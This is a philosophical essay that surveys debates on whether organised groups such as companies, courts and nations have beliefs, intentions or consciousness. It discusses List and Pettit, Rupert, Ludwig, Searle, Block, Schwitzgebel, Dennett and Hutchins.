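In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit conclude that a rational group cannot simply reflect its members' opinions on each issue, and so has to develop a mind of its own. In their view, a group's attitudes *supervene* on its members' contributions, which means that the attitudes cannot differ unless the contributions do. But the group's attitude on a question need not depend on what its members think about that question.

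Someone who knew only what every worker thought about the sacrifice could not be certain what the company would decide. Suppose the company always follows the workers' votes on the premises. A worker can vote on the three premises in eight ways, and rejects the sacrifice in seven of them. All three workers therefore reject it in 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations. The company still makes the sacrifice in six of these, where each worker rejects a different premise, but not in the other 337.

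Irina Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that List and Pettit assume the existence of the group agent they set out to find. When no procedure can combine the members' judgements, one could say that the members have failed to form a group view, loosen the conditions on the procedure, or observe that people often accept a result without caring whether it is logically perfect. She is right that an impossibility theorem cannot by itself show that anything exists. A spreadsheet has no mind, but one that counted the workers' votes would produce the same conclusions as the company.

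The claim that the workers failed to form a view, however, does not fit a case where the company then cancels the pay rise and orders the guard. The dilemma refutes one version of the shorthand reading, which holds that a group's judgement is always what most of its members think about the same question. Showing that the group is an agent also requires showing that it acts on its judgements and adjusts its methods when they fail.

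Leo Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group agent could begin. According to Pettit, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason together as a group. But an undertaking seems to need an agent to make it, and the group agent does not exist yet. The puzzle is less serious if people can act together without forming an agent. For example, the founders of a company can each promise to abide by its future votes, and the company can begin from those promises.

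### List's argument from explanation

List gives a more direct argument that group agents are real. His first premise is that we cannot explain the behaviour of certain organised groups without ascribing agency to them. His second is that if we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we are provisionally justified in believing that it really has that property. We are therefore provisionally justified in believing that these groups are agents.

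List supports the first premise with examples from the social sciences. Economists model firms as rational actors, and some theorists of international relations model states the same way, for example by treating the Cold War as a game between the United States and the Soviet Union. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested maximiser better than any human being does. The second premise comes from a general policy of believing in whatever we need to explain the phenomena. Physicists, for example, accept that electromagnetic fields exist because they cannot explain certain phenomena without them. This justification is provisional, since a later theory may explain the phenomena without the property, or there may be some special reason to doubt the present theory.

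The argument covers only groups whose behaviour we cannot explain without treating them as agents, and List thinks many collectives fail this test. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment fail because treating them as one agent explains nothing about where they go. Workers on strike also fail, as do villagers who cooperate to provide something that benefits them all. They may share intentions and achieve something together, but in his view the agents are still the individual workers and villagers. Disagreement within a group does not disqualify it. A party whose factions fight over its direction can still be an agent if its overall conduct makes sense only when we treat it as one.

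Markets, like groups of pedestrians, do not qualify as having intentions of their own, because the actions of the individuals in them are enough to explain the outcome. An economist can explain why the price of wheat rises after a bad harvest by describing how buyers and sellers act when there is less wheat. Saying that the market wanted a higher price would add nothing to this explanation.

List's evidence from economics is weaker than it looks. Some economists argue that competition eliminates firms that do not maximise profit. If so, economists need only treat firms as if they had that goal, and their theory could be just as successful if no firm had any intentions. Better evidence would be a firm that kept to a plan, noticed when the plan was failing and found another way to carry it out.

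### Whether the members' attitudes explain enough

Robert Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, rejects the first premise. He takes the sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" and asks what the intention would explain. Suppose Sally receives a job offer from Microsoft, an office key and regular payments from the company's account. The members of a hiring committee voted to appoint her, someone in the personnel department sent the letter, and others arranged the payments. Once we know what these people thought and did, attributing a further intention to Microsoft itself explains nothing more.

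Rupert can accept that the sentence about Microsoft is true. According to the 2000 census, the average American family had 3.14 members. Facts about many families made that true, or nearly so, even though no family contains 0.14 of a person. Facts about many employees can make the sentence about Microsoft true in the same way.

Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, applies the same reasoning to a case that looks more like a discursive dilemma. Every judge on an appeal court votes to uphold a conviction, although none of them believes that the defendant is guilty. Each judge has a reason for her vote. One may feel bound by precedent, another may fear a riot if the defendant goes free, and a third may think that courts should decide by voting on premises. These reasons fully explain the ruling, so it is simpler not to attribute to the court a belief that its members lack.

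Rupert complains that defenders of group minds often overlook opinions of this second kind, about how the group should decide. Each worker thinks that the sacrifice is a bad idea, but may also think that the company should abide by its votes on the premises. If they all agree that the result is the company's decision, that is enough to explain why the payroll clerk cancels the rise.

Defenders of group minds reply that Rupert's argument would rule out too much. Neuroscientists may one day explain everything a person does by the activity of her neurons, and if a complete lower-level explanation makes beliefs unnecessary, then individual people have no beliefs either. Rupert answers that neurons and beliefs belong to different sciences. Psychologists find patterns that neuroscientists could describe only as a jumble of unrelated brain states, and this is a reason to accept that beliefs exist.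 But we should not assume more beliefs than we need, and group beliefs would only add to the number, since they are supposed to be the same kind of thing as members' beliefs.

This answer is weaker if a group's belief is not an additional item. A theory that already includes the bricks in a wall does not become simpler by denying that there is a wall. Rupert considers a similar possibility. A stone has a mass even if the masses of its parts produce all the effects, because the theory of mass implies that it has one. A group could likewise have beliefs if the theory of belief implied that anything with the right internal organisation has them. Rupert objects that no ordinary group's organisation is similar enough to a human mind's.

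### One decision, many combinations of opinion

A second reply to Rupert is that many different sets of individual attitudes can produce the same group decision. A premise passes in the workers' company if nobody rejects it or if only one of the three workers does, so it can pass in four ways. All three premises therefore pass in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of opinion. All three workers favour the sacrifice in one of these combinations, exactly two favour it in 21, only one does in 36, and nobody does in six.

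An observer can explain why the company bought the guard by saying that it judged the danger serious, the device effective and the loss bearable. That explanation is true in all 64 combinations. A list of the three workers' opinions describes only one of them and includes details that made no difference. For example, the company would still have bought the guard if worker 2 had thought the danger serious.

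Rupert can reply that a simple statement about individuals covers all 64 combinations without mentioning any belief of the company: for each premise, at least two workers accepted it. This reply succeeds for a small committee with a fixed voting rule.

Explaining an organisation's behaviour through its members alone is harder when its members and rules change. For example, a retailer might try for ten years to enter the French market. Regulators stop it from buying a French chain, so it opens its own shops. The shops lose money, so it sells online instead. Meanwhile, it replaces its entire board and moves the planning from a committee to a single executive. We could describe the individuals behind each step, but their votes, memos and orders have little in common except that each helped the company towards France. Someone who knows the company's aim can predict that it will look for another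 route when one closes, without knowing who will be in charge by then.

Rupert allows explanations to include physical things that people use, such as documents, so he could say that successive managers read the same written strategy and each decided to follow it. A defender of group agency can accept this account of how the aim survived. The two sides would then agree about all the events but disagree about whether a strategy that staff treat as binding, and revise in light of results, is the company's intention or only a cause of the staff's own intentions.

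Spiegel thinks the brevity of group-level explanations has no bearing on what exists. The gas laws are much shorter than a description of every particle in a gas, but physicists can derive them from the statistics of the particles. She expects that scientists will increasingly be able to explain collective behaviour through individuals in the same way. But physicists who accept this derivation still believe that gases have temperatures. They rule out a temperature that could vary while everything about the particles stayed the same. List and Pettit similarly say that group attitudes supervene on members' contributions, which means that a group's attitudes could not vary while those contributions stayed the same.

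List and Pettit also claim that outsiders who think only about a group's members have little chance of predicting or persuading the group. Rupert finds this puzzling, because the procedures List and Pettit describe make it clear exactly whom to approach. If a committee assigns each premise to a subgroup of specialists, someone who wants to change its conclusion should talk to the subgroup that is easiest to win over. American lobbyists work this way. List and Pettit's claim is most plausible when outsiders cannot see the procedure. For example, a foreign government may know what another state has done for years without knowing which of its officials decided it.

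The philosopher Lars Moen also doubts that treating groups as agents helps to predict what they do, because members act strategically towards one another. In the workers' company, for example, Worker 1 believes that the danger is serious but does not want to lose the pay rise. If he votes that the danger is not serious, that premise fails by 2 to 1, he keeps the pay rise, and the company's official view becomes that there is no serious danger. An observer relying on that view would expect the company to turn down a free guard. But two of the three workers believe that the danger is serious and would gladly vote for one.

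Here the members' private opinions predict better than the group's recorded judgement. List's first premise would therefore be false of a group whose members constantly vote this way, though it could still be true of one whose members mostly report what they think. The premise has to be checked for each group, and a constitution and voting procedure are not enough to establish it.

### Acting in a role

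Critics of group minds have to explain what people mean when they say that a company signed a contract or a court freed a prisoner. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig has developed a detailed answer in which individuals are the only agents. In his account, when four people carry a piano, the single event has four agents, and the group is not a fifth. "They carried the piano" is true because each of them contributed to the carrying. If they did it intentionally, each intended to do a share of it under a plan for carrying it together.

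Companies seem harder to analyse in this way, because a company can sign a contract when only one person signs. Ludwig answers that people assign roles to one another, much as they give pieces of paper the status of money. If the members of an organisation accept that its finance director may sign for them, her signature counts as the company's. On Ludwig's view, talk of the company as an agent is a manner of speaking, which literally means that somebody acted in a role that others had assigned.

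Spiegel reaches a similar view from anthropology, drawing on Michael Tomasello's account of how early humans learned to cooperate. Hunters who pursue an antelope together share a goal, and each knows his own part and the others'. Tomasello contrasts them with chimpanzees, which coordinate their positions when they hunt monkeys, although each wants to catch the prey for itself. As human groups grew too large for everyone to know everyone else, people came to rely on conventions they had all learned. In Spiegel's reading, nothing in this history requires a group agent; individuals synchronise their intentions, and "we" is a convenient abbreviation.

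These accounts explain how one person's act can count as the act of many, but they explain less about why the person in the role does one thing rather than another. Suppose worker 3 is also the company's treasurer. She thinks the loss of pay is unbearable, yet she cancels the pay rise. Ludwig can correctly say that she intends to carry out whatever the votes require. But to predict what she will do, we have to know what the votes require, which is the judgement List and Pettit ascribe to the company.

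List could also accept most of Ludwig's analysis. List says that organised groups often rely on joint action, which may be an ingredient of group agency without being sufficient for it. They disagree about whether people acting in roles can together form something with its own representations and aims. The fact that a company acts only through its officers does not settle this.

Ludwig and Rupert both emphasise that groups do nothing directly. A person warns the police by flipping a switch, and flips the switch by moving her hand. A company can flip a switch only if somebody moves a hand, so each thing it does is also something a person does. Rupert suggests that an automated factory might be an exception. A benefits agency whose software refuses incomplete claims overnight, when no clerk is at work, might be another. People wrote and deployed the software, but none of them refuses any particular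 claim.

### Whether group agents are useful fictions

Group agents might not exist even if our explanations need them. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three versions of the claim that they are fictions. The first is that ascribing agency to a group is a metaphor, like calling the sea angry. The second is that the agency really belongs to some other person or set of people. The third is that our theory of the social world can do without group agents.

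The metaphor view has trouble with cases in which ascribing a goal supports detailed predictions. Knowing the retailer's aim lets people predict its next move, whereas calling the sea angry doesn't help anyone predict what it will do when a harbour wall blocks its way. The second view is right about some companies. If a founder makes every decision, "the company wants to expand" may mean only that she does. But this view does not fit the workers' company, because nobody there holds the judgement that the company acts on. Rupert's argument supports the third view, and whether that view is correct depends on List's first premise.

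Another version of the charge grants the first premise and attacks the second. Scientists often rely on assumptions they know are false. Engineers treat water as continuous when they calculate how it flows through pipes, although it consists of molecules, and they could not do most of their calculations otherwise. This is no reason to believe that water is continuous. By the same reasoning, economists and diplomats may need to treat firms and states as agents even if no such agents exist.

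List can reply that engineers have an independent reason to reject the claim that water is continuous. A better-supported theory describes the molecules, and engineers can use it to work out the scale at which the assumption of continuity will fail. List's second premise provides only a provisional justification, which special reasons of this kind can defeat. Pointing out that companies consist of people isn't enough to defeat it for companies, since List agrees that they do.

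The reply protects some group agents better than others. The textbook firm, which always knows its costs and maximises its profit, is an idealisation, like treating water as continuous. Economists know that real firms have incomplete information and quarrelling departments, and they can often say when this will matter. By contrast, a company's staff can read its five-year plan, compare the results with it and act on the gap, and an investigator can check whether they do. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, makes the charge of fiction against List and Pettit's account in particular. The charge is most convincing when a model ascribes beliefs and goals to a group and nothing in the group keeps track of them.

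List and Pettit also give a moral argument for group agents. If we blame only the individuals who carried out a misdeed, they say, the other members have no incentive to change the structure that made it possible. Spiegel discusses the penalty of about five billion dollars that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook for violating users' privacy. She objects that such a penalty may harm employees who lose their jobs and investors who lose their savings, even though they knew nothing about the violations. She adds that it may distract from the search for the people responsible.

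Her objection is a reason to design penalties more carefully, but it is little evidence of whether Facebook is an agent. A fine can hurt innocent people even if the company intended the violation. A fine might also improve a company's conduct even if the company had no intentions of its own, as long as its managers wanted to avoid another one. So we can't tell whether groups have intentions from the benefits or the injustice of holding them responsible.

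### Beliefs of the same kind as ours

Rupert's further objection would apply even if group-level explanations were indispensable. People use the word "jade" for two different minerals. They may likewise use "belief" for two different things when they say that a woman believes Britain should leave the European Union and that Britain believes it. If so, social scientists might need both notions, but a country would still not have beliefs in the sense that she does.

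Rupert proposes judging whether two things are of the same kind by looking at how scientists model them. A physicist can start with an equation for an ideal pendulum, add a term for friction, and add another for an outside force. The resulting family of equations describes many physical systems, which is good evidence that those systems are all oscillators. If researchers could extend their best models of human thought to companies by similar small steps, that would be evidence that companies think.

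Rupert doubts that organised groups can have intentions of their own. List and Pettit are functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief because of how it interacts with other states and affects behaviour. In human beings, a belief interacts with perception, memory, hope, fear and much else. If the definition of belief includes most of these connections, groups have no beliefs. If it includes very few, groups may qualify, but the definition may then be too thin to explain anything about people. List and Pettit need a definition between these extremes, and Rupert thinks their three conditions for agency are too schematic to provide one.

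Rupert also argues that groups are less flexible than people. The United States Supreme Court decides cases and a basketball team plays basketball, but neither does much else as a group. A human being can play chess, tell a joke and study for a medical exam. A person is also far more flexible than any single mechanism in her brain, whereas a group is usually less flexible than each of its members. Rupert thinks this suggests that a group is more like a specialised tool that intelligent people have built together than like an intelligent being. Large companies and states are more versatile than a court, but he is right that their members can do many things the organisations cannot.

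Pettit's claims are fairly modest, since his *Corporate Agency* (2017) describes corporate agents as artificial entities that lack many features of natural persons. Someone can accept this, and most of what Rupert says about human psychology, and still hold that a company has intentions. Leaving consciousness aside, an intention defined as a commitment that guides action does not require fear, dreams or a sense of humour. Rupert treats the matter as open to new evidence and does not claim to have proved that groups cannot think.

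The definition requires more than a group of people who happen to want the same thing. Suppose that every manager in the benefits agency privately dislikes paying claims, and that each finds small ways to delay them. The managers then have similar intentions, but the agency need not have any. Suppose instead that the board has adopted a spending limit, and that the regional offices report against it every month and look for new savings whenever a court forbids an old one. If the offices keep doing this after the original managers have left, even though some of the new managers think the limit is unjust, there is good reason to say that the agency intends to stay within it.

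## Whether having goals requires being conscious

One could object that only a conscious being can mean or want anything, so an organisation's goals are at best borrowed from its members. A shopping list is about milk because the person who wrote it wants milk, not because the list does. Similarly, even if a benefits agency keeps to a spending limit for years, through court rulings and changes of management, on this view the limit means something only to the people who read it.

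### Searle's argument

The philosopher John Searle gave a well-known argument for tying goals to consciousness. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), he criticized psychologists and linguists who explained vision and language by rules that nobody could ever become aware of. His *connection principle* holds that a state can be about something only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious.

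Searle's argument starts from the fact that people think of things under particular aspects. A woman who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H2O, although they are the same stuff. In Searle's view, facts about her behaviour and her neurons can never fully capture that difference. When she is asleep, she still wants to learn Italian, but only neural activity is going on in her head. Searle concludes that her wish keeps its aspect only because her brain could produce it as a conscious thought. If a company cannot have conscious thoughts, then by this principle it has no aims of its own.

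Kirk Ludwig, who analyses a company's acts as the acts of people in roles, accepts Searle's connection principle but not his argument for it. Ludwig (1993) points out in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle* that Searle needs the claim that the sleeper's neurons are not enough to give her wish its aspect. If this means only that a description of the neurons does not logically entail a description of the wish, the neurons could still cause the wish to have its aspect, and consciousness need not be involved. If Searle means that neurons can never cause this, her waking thoughts would lack aspects too, which he denies. And if he means that neurons can do it for conscious thoughts but not for unconscious ones, he has assumed what he set out to prove. Fodor and Lepore complain in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that Searle's whole case is that he can think of nothing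 except a connection to consciousness that would separate real meaning from merely apparent meaning.

### The functionalist answer

Functionalists can say that a state is a belief or a desire because of the part it plays in producing behaviour, not because it is conscious. If they are right, creatures with brains unlike ours can share our beliefs and desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

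Functionalists can also explain aspects. An agency might aim to pay people who are entitled, or to pay people whose files are complete. As long as these are the same people, the payments look the same. But the two aims would lead the agency to act differently if it learned that many entitled people had incomplete files. Searle can reply that a person's aim also involves how its object appears to her. Functionalists can accept this about people and still deny that every aim requires such an appearance.

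The word "borrowed" also fits some group goals badly. The workers' company that votes on premises buys a safety device although every worker thinks it should not. The workers supply the words and give them their meaning, but the company cannot have borrowed the judgement that it should buy the device, because no worker held that judgement.

### A nation that plays the part of a brain

Functionalism is harder to believe about feelings than about goals. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block tried to refute the claim that being in pain is just being in a state with the right causes and effects. He considered a version of functionalism that describes a mind by a table, like a simple computer program. Each line gives the output and next state for a particular current state and input.

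Block imagines a body that looks human but has a head full of tiny men. Signals from the senses switch on lights, buttons control the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man follows one line of a table of rules. For example, when the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. If the table describes you, the body will behave as you would, although no man's job takes much intelligence.

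In the next version, the people of China replace the tiny men for an hour. Block chose China because it had a billion inhabitants. Two-way radios link them to one another and to the artificial body, and satellites display the state card to everyone. Functionalism implies that this system feels whatever you would feel. Block doubts that it feels anything. If it doesn't, feelings must involve more than causes and effects.

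He considers the objection that the nation would work too slowly to have a mind. He replies that we might meet intelligent beings so slow that we could see them conversing only in time-lapse films. In *The China Brain*, a shortened version of the article, he also admits that a lump of grey matter seems no more likely to have feelings than a crowd does. But we know that we have brains and feelings, and we don't know that crowds have feelings. The system's winces are also poor evidence of pain, because its makers designed it to wince as we do.

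The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a billion people would be too few to simulate a human mind. They put the minimum at 10 to the power of 30,000,000, according to *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987). Nobody can picture that many people, so there seems to be little reason to trust intuitions about them.

Block's doubt extends to all the system's mental states, but it is strongest for feelings. In situations where you would be hungry, the artificial body would look for food, and if the kitchen were locked, it would try the shop. Someone can agree with Block that the system feels no hunger and still say that it is looking for food.

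### Schwitzgebel on the United States

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws the opposite lesson from cases like Block's. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), he argues that materialists, who believe that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised, should accept the conclusion in his title.

Schwitzgebel argues that materialists, who usually accept that rabbits are conscious, should also accept that aliens who talk, joke and philosophise as we do would be conscious, whatever they were made of. He describes two such species. The supersquids of Sirius have brains spread over a thousand tentacles. They can detach these tentacles and send them across the sea, while light signals keep them working as one mind. If supersquids are conscious, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts. The antheads of Antares look like woolly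 mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons. If they are conscious, a group of animals can itself be conscious.

There could also be squidbits, which are built like supersquids but are only as intelligent as rabbits. Anyone who thinks rabbits and supersquids are conscious has little reason to deny that squidbits are too. So a group doesn't have to be very intelligent to be conscious.

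Schwitzgebel argues that the United States has the features that materialists use to explain consciousness. One is that its parts exchange a large amount of information. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one three-hundredth of what these cells receive counts as information from other people, the country also has 10¹⁴ connections. It also pursues goals, responds to threats, monitors itself through its census, and tells other countries its position on foreign affairs.

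This last step is the weakest. The arithmetic includes all the information that reaches people's eyes, and Schwitzgebel concedes that very little of it gets any further, though he thinks the same is true of signals between neurons. He also accepts that a huge download would not be conscious, so the argument depends on how the information is organised. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the objection, that the country may lack the right organisation because most of its sophisticated processing happens inside individual people rather than between them. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a creature controlled by two little people who sit inside it and talk to each other. Each of them would have a mind, but the creature probably would not have one of its own. He replies that a rabbit is conscious even though it, too, may detect a snake mostly within one part, its visual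 system, which then passes the result to the rest of the animal.

A materialist can avoid the conclusion that the United States is conscious by claiming that nobody is conscious, that only creatures with language are, or that only creatures with neurons are. Schwitzgebel finds all three claims hard to accept, and the second may not exclude the United States, since it issues statements and threats. He is unsure whether he has shown that the country is conscious or has only challenged materialists to explain why it isn't. He reports in *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers* (2014) that when he emailed prominent materialists, about half of those who answered did not rule out that the country is conscious.

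If he is right, the United States is conscious, so Searle's principle does not rule out its having goals. The principle could rule out goals only in groups that are not conscious.

### Conscious wholes with conscious parts

Materialists could also adopt an *anti-nesting principle*, which says that a conscious being cannot have conscious parts. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed one for pain, to avoid saying that a swarm of bees could feel it. Block answered with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. You live among these people and eat food made of their ships until your body is mostly made of ships too. Your brain still works as before, and it is hard to believe that you would have stopped feeling pain.

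François Kammerer offers a narrower principle in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Even if a whole behaves as if it were conscious, he holds that it is not conscious if it behaves that way only because some of its parts have conscious thoughts about it, and would stop if no part had them. This rules out the United States if its conduct depends on officials, soldiers and voters who think about what the country should do. It doesn't rule out the antheads, since no insect in them has conscious thoughts about the mammoth.

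Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, raises three concerns. One is that the principle leaves room for other conscious groups of people, which is all he wanted to establish. It might even leave room for the United States, by which he means a scattered object made up of people and perhaps their computers and roads. Citizens may instead be thinking of a government or a territory.

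A more serious concern is that the principle would make a group's consciousness depend on its members' moods. Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious group that sees part of the Tonga Trench through video feeds managed by a man named Leo. On Monday Leo doesn't know that the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose its view. On Thursday he feels better and no longer needs that motive. The principle seems to imply that the group's visual experience vanishes on Wednesday and returns on Thursday, although the group processes the same pictures throughout. Kammerer could say that Leo's thought was never strictly required, since someone without it could do the job. But functionalists think that simple, unconscious steps could in theory do any job, so on that reading the principle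 might never apply.

Schwitzgebel also doubts the reason behind the principle. Kammerer argues that we should not ascribe consciousness to a group if its members' minds already explain what it does, because the simpler explanation is better. By the same reasoning, we might not need to ascribe consciousness to humans if their cells already explain what they do. The group-level explanation is also sometimes simpler. For example, an army landed at a certain beach because the beach offered the clearest path to the capital. Explaining the landing by the motives of every general and private would take far longer.

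Even if Kammerer is right, his principle rules out only the group's consciousness. He can still accept that the United States behaves in an organised, goal-directed way.

### Awareness without experience

*What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2015) separates two things people call consciousness. *Awareness* is having information available for use, as when the FBI is aware of a fact in an investigation. *Experience* is what it feels like to be someone, for example someone with a headache. List thinks that groups can literally be aware of things, and that his university even has something like sleep, when its offices close over the holidays and it responds only to emergencies such as a scandal. But he doubts that groups have more than a trace of experience.

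His argument relies on integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and others. The theory ties a system's level of experience to a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how much the system's parts depend on one another. To calculate Φ in the simplified version List uses, you divide the system into two parts, A and B. You hold A's present state fixed, set B's at random, and measure in bits how uncertain this makes A's next state. You do the same with A and B swapped and add the two results. Then you find the division for which this sum, divided by the number of components in the smaller part, is lowest. The sum for that division is Φ.

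If two offices are each open or closed on a given day, and each does the opposite of what it did the day before, neither depends on the other and Φ is 0. If each instead copies what the other did the day before, randomising one makes the other completely unpredictable the next day. That gives one bit in each direction, so Φ is 2.

List expects Φ to be low in real organisations, far below its value in the brain of a rat or mouse, because their departments are fairly self-contained, a board would keep much of its order if some members acted at random, and most of the thinking happens inside individuals. The point about departments fits the definition best, because Φ is low in any system that can be divided into parts that exchange little information. But List estimates Φ without calculating it, and the theory is controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a mechanical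 number-crunching system with a very high Φ and no sign of intelligence. List replies that his argument only requires a high Φ to be necessary for much experience, not sufficient.

### What people ascribe to groups

Block, Putnam and their critics all appeal to what seems absurd, and experimenters have tested how widely people share these reactions. In *Intuitions about consciousness*, Knobe and Prinz (2008) found that participants thought it natural to say that a company intends something. Participants also accepted statements that a company was upset, but resisted statements that it was *feeling* upset. Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people distinguish experience from other mental states and deny that groups have it.

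Sytsma and Machery object that companies also differ from people in how they work and behave, so people judging them may be responding to those differences rather than to a lack of experience. They also found no significant difference in how acceptable people judged "Microsoft is depressed" and "Microsoft is feeling depressed". In another experiment, with 63 participants, adding context to the statements made people significantly more willing to ascribe mental states, including feelings, to groups, but made no difference for individuals.

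Culture may also affect the answers. In a 2010 study that List cites, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian concluded that the intuition that groups have no experiences is to some extent specific to certain cultures.

People are more likely to call a foreseen side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is beneficial, a pattern known as the Knobe effect. *The Group Knobe Effect* reports experiments that found the same pattern for groups, even when the wording attributed the intention to the group itself rather than to each member.

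Intuitions about groups are weak evidence of what groups are like, because they change with a few added words, with culture and with the harm done. Even if everyone shared the intuition that groups can't be conscious, that would not settle the matter. As Huebner notes, it is just as hard to imagine how neurons, blood and bones could be conscious. The experiments show that people readily say a company intends something without implying that it feels anything. So anyone who claims that intending requires feeling needs an argument like Searle's, not just an appeal to what the word "intend" means.

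### Which goals survive without feeling

Even if groups feel nothing, they can still have control goals, selected functions and as-if goals, because none of these requires the group to feel anything. Members' feelings may help to explain why a practice persists, as when an office party survives because the staff enjoy it, but those feelings are not the group's.

It is less certain that groups that feel nothing can have intentions, because a sound argument for the connection principle would show that they can't. Without such an argument, there is good reason to think that they can have intentions too. Someone who intends to catch the 8.15 train still intends to while she sleeps, and a spending limit can likewise guide an agency that feels nothing.

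But the agency would not mind missing its limit. List concludes from this that an oil company should answer for its spills but should have only those rights that serve the interests of individual people.

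## Where the agent begins and ends, and how to test for one

If a group can have aims without feeling anything, observers can look for those aims in what the group does. But almost any behaviour fits some aim, so a useful test for an agent has to exclude things that merely behave in a regular way. Few groups have a clear boundary, so whoever applies the test also has to decide which people and machines to include. A benefits agency, for example, buys software, borrows staff and follows a ministry's orders.

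### Predicting by beliefs and desires

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett compares three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance relies on the thing's materials and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though they would need physics if someone filled it with liquid helium. Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what the thing ought to believe, given its position in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

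For Dennett, observers are free to take the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. To answer the objection that the stance is a shortcut for people who know too little physics, he imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour by tracking every particle. They could foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But he, or countless other people, could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and Martians who didn't see this would be missing a real pattern.

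The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen applied this idea to organisations in *Organizations as true believers* (2002) and restates her view in *Shaping the Institutional Mind* (2025). She argues that if people can consistently and usefully interpret an organisation's complex behaviour from the intentional stance, they have every reason to think it is an agent. Its beliefs are dispositions of the whole organisation, so they don't have to be in any member's head. *Interpreting Organizations* adds that an agent needs a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and which carries authority and responsibility. A board seems to take up such a point of view when it asks what would be best for the company, whatever each director would prefer, but drivers choosing between two roads do not.

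Tollefsen also argues that treating institutions as agents makes them more like agents. In 1987 an American appeals court heard a case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report a customer's cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. By her account, no employee knew about both the transactions and the rule, but the court held that the bank had the combined knowledge of its staff. Most banks now use software that tracks such transactions. So a prediction that treats a bank as knowing its own transactions may succeed today because courts have insisted that banks should know them. The prediction is still accurate, but its success is poor evidence of what banks were like before.

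### The lectern

The most common complaint about Dennett's test is that everything passes it. He gives the example of a lectern. Suppose it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett replies that we learn nothing new about the lectern by taking the stance. We already knew it would stay where it was, and we made up a belief and a desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance often yields predictions that we could not practically get any other way.

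*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a further restriction, the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those cases. In every case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. By contrast, one mechanism explains every case in which a simple thermostat turns on the heating, so there is no need to mention a desire for warmth.

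The condition also separates two descriptions of the benefits agency. "It refuses any claim with a missing document" describes one procedure, which explains every such refusal. "It keeps spending below a limit" might cover a longer list of required documents one year, a new identity check the next and slower appeals the year after. If these measures share only their effect on spending, the aim explains them together, which no single procedure does.

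Dennett is willing to grant a thermostat a few crude beliefs, but he doubts that they are about temperature. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it a way to see, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, it would suit fewer other jobs, and we would have more reason to say that its beliefs were about room temperature. A program that checks whether a file contains five documents could likewise work in a library or a passport office. An organisation that reads court rulings, forecasts unemployment and negotiates with the treasury could not easily do a different job without reorganising itself.

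### A team that finds its position

Organisations also spread their work over people and equipment, so it can be hard to say who or what is doing the thinking. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Hutchins describes how a team on the bridge of a US Navy ship worked out its position. In open water one person usually does this, but near a harbour the calculations can be too much for one person.

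Sailors on each side of the ship sight landmarks through an instrument and read the bearing, or compass direction, of each. They report the numbers by telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log. A plotter draws each bearing as a line on a chart. The ship must be on every line, so its position is where the lines cross. The team then repeats the process.

Hutchins treats the whole team, with its instruments and charts, as one system that computes. Information about a landmark becomes a number on a dial, then spoken words, then handwriting and finally a pencil line. He argues that nobody could predict the abilities of such a system from those of its members. A navigation tool lets a person do things they could not do without it. The system's abilities also depend on the pattern of communication. When Hutchins simulated groups of simple neural networks, he found that more communication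 did not always improve the result.

In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, Ludwig accepts that thinking can be spread over a group, but denies that the group therefore thinks. His examples come mainly from experiments on group problem-solving, but the argument applies to the ship. Defenders of group thought argue that because a navigator who fixes a position alone is thinking, a team that goes through the same process is thinking too. Ludwig objects to this inference on two readings of "the same process". If it means turning the same information into the same answer, then a machine that looked up every answer in a gigantic table would also be thinking. If it means taking the same steps, the team doesn't take them, because the lone navigator's thinking does not include a telephone call between two sailors. Imagining such a call inside her head would give us no reason to count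 it as a thought.

Ludwig gives a similar answer about groups that assemble a radio although no member remembers every step. Each member remembers some steps and knows whom to ask about the rest, which fully explains how the group builds the radio. The knowledge is spread across the members as the design of a house is spread across separate blueprints for each floor.

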